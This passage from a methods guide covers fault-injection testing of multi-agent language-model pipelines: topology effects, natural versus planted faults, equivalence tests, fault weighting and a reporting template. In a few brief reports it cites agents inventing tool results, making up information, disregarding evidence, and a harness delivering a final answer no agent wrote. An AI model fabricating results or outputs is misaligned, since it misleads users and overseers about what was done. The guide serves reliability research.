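Flat's success rate was 53%, compared with about 3% for the other two pipelines. Much of this lead comes from where the faults occur. Five of the six faults affect the evidence handoff, which Flat's second copy bypasses. In the other pipelines, evidence deleted at the handoff after the worker's last tool call cannot be recovered.

The site administration tasks show this clearly. These are the success rates after a lost message with DeepSeek V4 Flash:

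| Pipeline | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

After an observation was lost, the worker later received another table from the website in 82 of 110 Sequential and Hierarchical runs, and 74 of those 82 runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. None of the 110 matched runs made another tool call after the evidence was lost. Another chance to get the information protected a run, and a second path is only one way to provide that chance.

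The result is informative about whether the deciding agent uses its second copy and whether it chooses correctly when the copies disagree, because the design doesn't guarantee either. Flat's advantage over the other pipelines was about 66.5 points when the evidence was lost but only about 42 when it was corrupted.

A second set of runs shows how much the mix of faults matters. Of the five faults in that set, only these two hit the evidence handoff, and Flat gained less than one point with each of the other three. If all five are weighted equally, Flat's average gain is about 22 points, less than half its lead in the main experiment.

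A tester who wants to extend a result to a new topology should trace which copies of the information each fault can reach, then inject faults both before and after every new branch. Suppose the filings pipeline gains a direct route from the researcher to the reviewer. The reviewer could then catch a figure that changes on its way to the analyst. The new route can't help if the researcher misread the filing, because both copies then contain the same wrong figure, $71.2 billion. Giving the reviewer the filing itself could help in both cases.

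### New models

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, changing the model had much less effect than changing the topology. On 1,408 faulted cases shared by all three models and topologies, switching models rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the Flat topology rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. The two changes rescued mostly different runs.

The choice of model still matters. With Flat, where some information usually survives, the clean-conditional loss ranged from 36.8% to 61.6% across models. But when the only copy of the evidence is gone, a better model has no evidence to work from, so the design limits how much changing the model could help.

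Natural error rates give another view of what changes with the model. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a chain in which a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answers after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviews the result. These are the planners' error rates on exam questions (AGIEval), programming (PythonIO) and logic (LogiQA):

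| Planner | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

The models rank in the same order by error rate on all three data sets, but GPT-4o's error rate is 14 times Gemini's on programming and less than twice Gemini's on logic. The order changed when the models worked alone, with GPT-4o getting 69% of the programming questions right and Claude 54%, perhaps because the prompts and answer formats differed. All three models are old, so their error rates matter less than the pattern.

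A stage's ability to repair errors isn't a fixed property of its model either. Barrak reports repair rates of 10.0% for Claude as executor and 1.3% for Gemini, and recommends Claude for that role. The paper describes these rates as totals over all experiments, but they match the results for AGIEval alone if each is read as a share of all cases. On that reading, the planners made 377 errors, and later stages corrected 179 wrong answers and turned 30 right ones wrong. The result, $377 - 179 + 30$, exactly matches the 228 wrong final answers.

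As executors, Claude repaired roughly 49% of the errors it received and Gemini roughly 14%. Claude often followed GPT-4o, which made many errors. Gemini followed only Claude or itself, which made fewer errors, and these were probably harder to repair. Replacing the planner can therefore change the same executor's repair rate.

The software around a model can also determine how it reacts to a fault. In Gurram's experiment, GPT-4o-mini seemed unaffected by a planted wrong argument, mainly because most of its tool calls were malformed and never ran. Once the software showed it which parameters the tools expected, its accuracy without a fault rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Claims about a model should therefore also name the software used with it.

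Extending the results to a new model requires rerunning the main comparison, with clean runs and a check that the faults still reach their targets. A claim about models in general would need tests on models from several developers. Yu and colleagues tested three models, all from the Qwen family, and acknowledge that they did not test other families.

### Faults that nobody planted

Natural faults differ from planted ones in kind. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 42% of 95 failed runs began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% began with something an agent made up, and 11% with an observation that an agent misread or ignored. Changing a figure in a handoff imitates the last two fairly well, but not bad decisions. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure, whereas most suites plant one fault at a time. A language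 model assigned these labels, and nobody measured how well they agree with human ones.

Testers are unlikely to think of some faults that occur naturally. The same study searched the logs of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then delivered a final answer that no agent had written.

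Natural errors also tend to occur on hard tasks, whereas testers often plant faults in tasks that the system has already solved, as *Aegis* does. A wrong answer planted on an easy question would probably be easier to repair, so planted faults may make a pipeline look better at correcting its own mistakes than it is. Barrak's AGIEval results suggest that errors on harder questions are harder to repair. Later stages reduced the number of wrong answers from 213 to 84 when GPT-4o was the planner, from 106 to 87 with Claude, and only from 58 to 57 with Gemini. The models in the later roles varied too, but the few questions that Gemini got wrong were probably hard for the others as well.

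Natural faults can also last for days. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents from systems with at least two AI components. In one, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a different embedding model, the component that turns text into numbers for comparison, but kept the old one for queries. The search returned irrelevant documents, and the system wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. A suite that alters one message per run would count this as a single fault, although the fault could affect every query during those nine days.

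The kinds of failure also change with the model. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, used the MAST failure modes to label 310 runs of an agent that investigates computer outages. Failed runs averaged 2.6 modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The agent lost its conversation history in 24% of runs with GPT-OSS-120B, 7% with Kimi-K2 and none with Gemini. Sebin and colleagues interpret the higher counts as a sign that errors compound, but a count of labels can't show that one problem caused another. Some common modes also do little harm. Over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs included repeated steps, and repeating a step is often sensible when checking whether a service has recovered.

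The best evidence for this step comes from directly comparing natural and planted errors of the same kind at the same stage. In the filings pipeline, the tester can check the researcher's figures in clean runs against the answer key and save every output that contains a wrong figure. The tester then runs the later stages from those outputs and compares how often the natural and planted errors reach the final report.

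A small sample might miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't establish that two settings are equivalent. An equivalence test fixes in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter and requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie within that margin. Gurram used one to check whether agents invent tool results as often with simulated tools as with real ones. The rates were 13.8% and 11.6% over 320 paired tasks, and the interval for the difference, from −5.3 to +0.6 points, lay within the 10-point margin. For GPT-4.1 alone, the difference was −8.8 points and the interval reached −15.7, outside the margin, so the result supports equivalence on average but not for every model. It also doesn't show that injected errors behave alike with simulated and real tools.

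Testing whether planted errors reach the report as often as natural ones can require many natural errors. If about 60% of errors reach the report, the test needs about 410 natural errors and 410 planted ones to have an 80% chance of showing that the two rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. If the researcher gets 2% of figures wrong, finding 410 natural errors means checking over 20,000 figures. A margin of 20 points may be more realistic, since it needs only about 100 of each kind of error, and finding 100 natural errors means checking about 5,000 figures.

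### Weighting faults by how often they occur

Most suites give every fault the same number of runs. Paul and Nandy, for example, ran 100 trials of one scenario for each of their 23 failure modes. In a plain average, each mode would count for 4.3% of the result, although outdated or mismatched indexes caused 10.7% of the incidents. Weights can correct this, but a fault's share of incidents is not the same as how often it occurs.

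The example below takes four of their failure modes. The incident counts follow from their published percentages, and the failure rates are invented.

| Fault | Incidents | Failure rate | Failure rate with a defence | Implied relative frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated index | 16 | 80% | 20% | 20 |
| Invented claim from poor search results | 12 | 50% | 40% | 24 |
| Tool timeout | 10 | 10% | 10% | 100 |
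| Wrong data type at a handoff | 8 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

Without the defence, the average failure rate is 45% if all faults are weighted equally and 50% if they are weighted by incidents. But a fault appears in an incident report only after it has caused a failure, so faults that usually cause failures are overrepresented. If every failure leads to a report, a fault's incident count is proportional to its frequency times its failure rate. Dividing the count by the failure rate therefore gives the relative frequencies in the last column. Weighted by these frequencies, the average failure rate is 28% (46 failures in 164 faults).

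Incident shares can be used directly for a different question, namely what share of incidents the defence would prevent. With $w_k$ for the incident share of fault $k$, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ for its failure rates without and with the defence, the answer is

$\sum_k w_k \left(1 - \dfrac{q_k}{p_k}\right)$.

The defence prevents 75% of failures from outdated indexes and 20% of those from invented claims, so it prevents $0.348 \times 0.75 + 0.261 \times 0.20 \approx 31\%$ of failures overall. The unweighted average failure rates, 45% without the defence and 27.5% with it, would give 39%.

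These weights are quite uncertain, even if they suit the pipeline. With 150 incidents, the 95% interval for the share of outdated indexes runs from about 7% to 17%, and the interval for wrong data types from 3% to 10%. The conversion to frequencies is also sensitive to low failure rates. If timeouts caused a failure in 5% of cases instead of 10%, the overall rate would drop from 28% to 17%.

The way incidents were selected adds uncertainty that the intervals don't include. Paul and Nandy accepted only incidents that had a documented cause and had affected users or alerted staff. Silent problems took an average of 4.2 days to notice, compared with 12 minutes for crashes, and those that nobody noticed are missing from the sample. If half the failures from outdated indexes went unreported, the overall rate in the example would be 34%. Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from open-source projects,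 mostly related to two frameworks, and the other 53 came from a few organisations.

Differences between systems can be larger still. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, made-up information started 7% of the failures in Magentic-One but 39% in CaptainAgent, which assembles a team for each task. A tester should therefore publish the result for each fault and try several plausible sets of weights when combining them. If one pipeline does better on every fault, it ranks higher whatever the weights. Otherwise, the report should state which weights would reverse the ranking.

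### A template for reporting results

The template below uses invented results for the filings pipeline.

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | When the researcher's cost figure is wrong, a check after the researcher lowers the share of wrong reports from 45% to 33%, a difference of 12 points (95% interval 2 to 22) |
| Population | Questions with numerical answers about annual filings of American manufacturers; the four-stage chain, with model versions, prompts, software and test dates |
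| Coverage | Wrong and outdated amounts in the researcher's output, plainly worded. Not tested: errors in the filing itself, other topologies, adaptive attackers |
| Runs behind the claim | 100 tasks, each run once with the check and once without; all scheduled faults applied |
| Scoring rules | A report is wrong if it states the planted figure as true or relies on it; halted runs listed separately |
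| Validation results | Harmless changes raised failures by 0.7 points (−5 to +6); judge's sensitivity and specificity listed for each condition |
| Natural errors | 20 of 40 reached the final report without the check, compared with 45 of 100 planted ones; too few to show equivalence within 10 points |
| Weights | Equal for both faults; results for each fault in an appendix |

If a report makes several claims, each needs its own count of supporting runs, like the 17 of 101 that He and colleagues had for the claim that agents disregard evidence.

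The report should also list the changes after which its results no longer apply without new runs:

| Change | What to run again |
| --- | --- |
| A model, its settings or a prompt at any stage | The main comparison, with clean runs, because the other stages may now receive different errors |
| The software that handles messages or tool calls | The same, after a check that faults still reach their targets |
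| A new route between stages, or a new source | Faults that enter before and after the new route or source |
| A new kind of document or user | Tasks from the new domain |
| The judge | The human-labelled sample, then the scoring of all saved outputs |
| An incident of a kind that the suite lacks | A new fault with its own clean runs |

Hosted models can change without notice, so some tests should run on a schedule. Repeating 50 faulted and 50 clean runs on the same tasks every week would almost certainly detect a jump in wrong reports from 33% to 60%. It would usually miss a rise to 40%, so the full suite still needs to run at fixed intervals.
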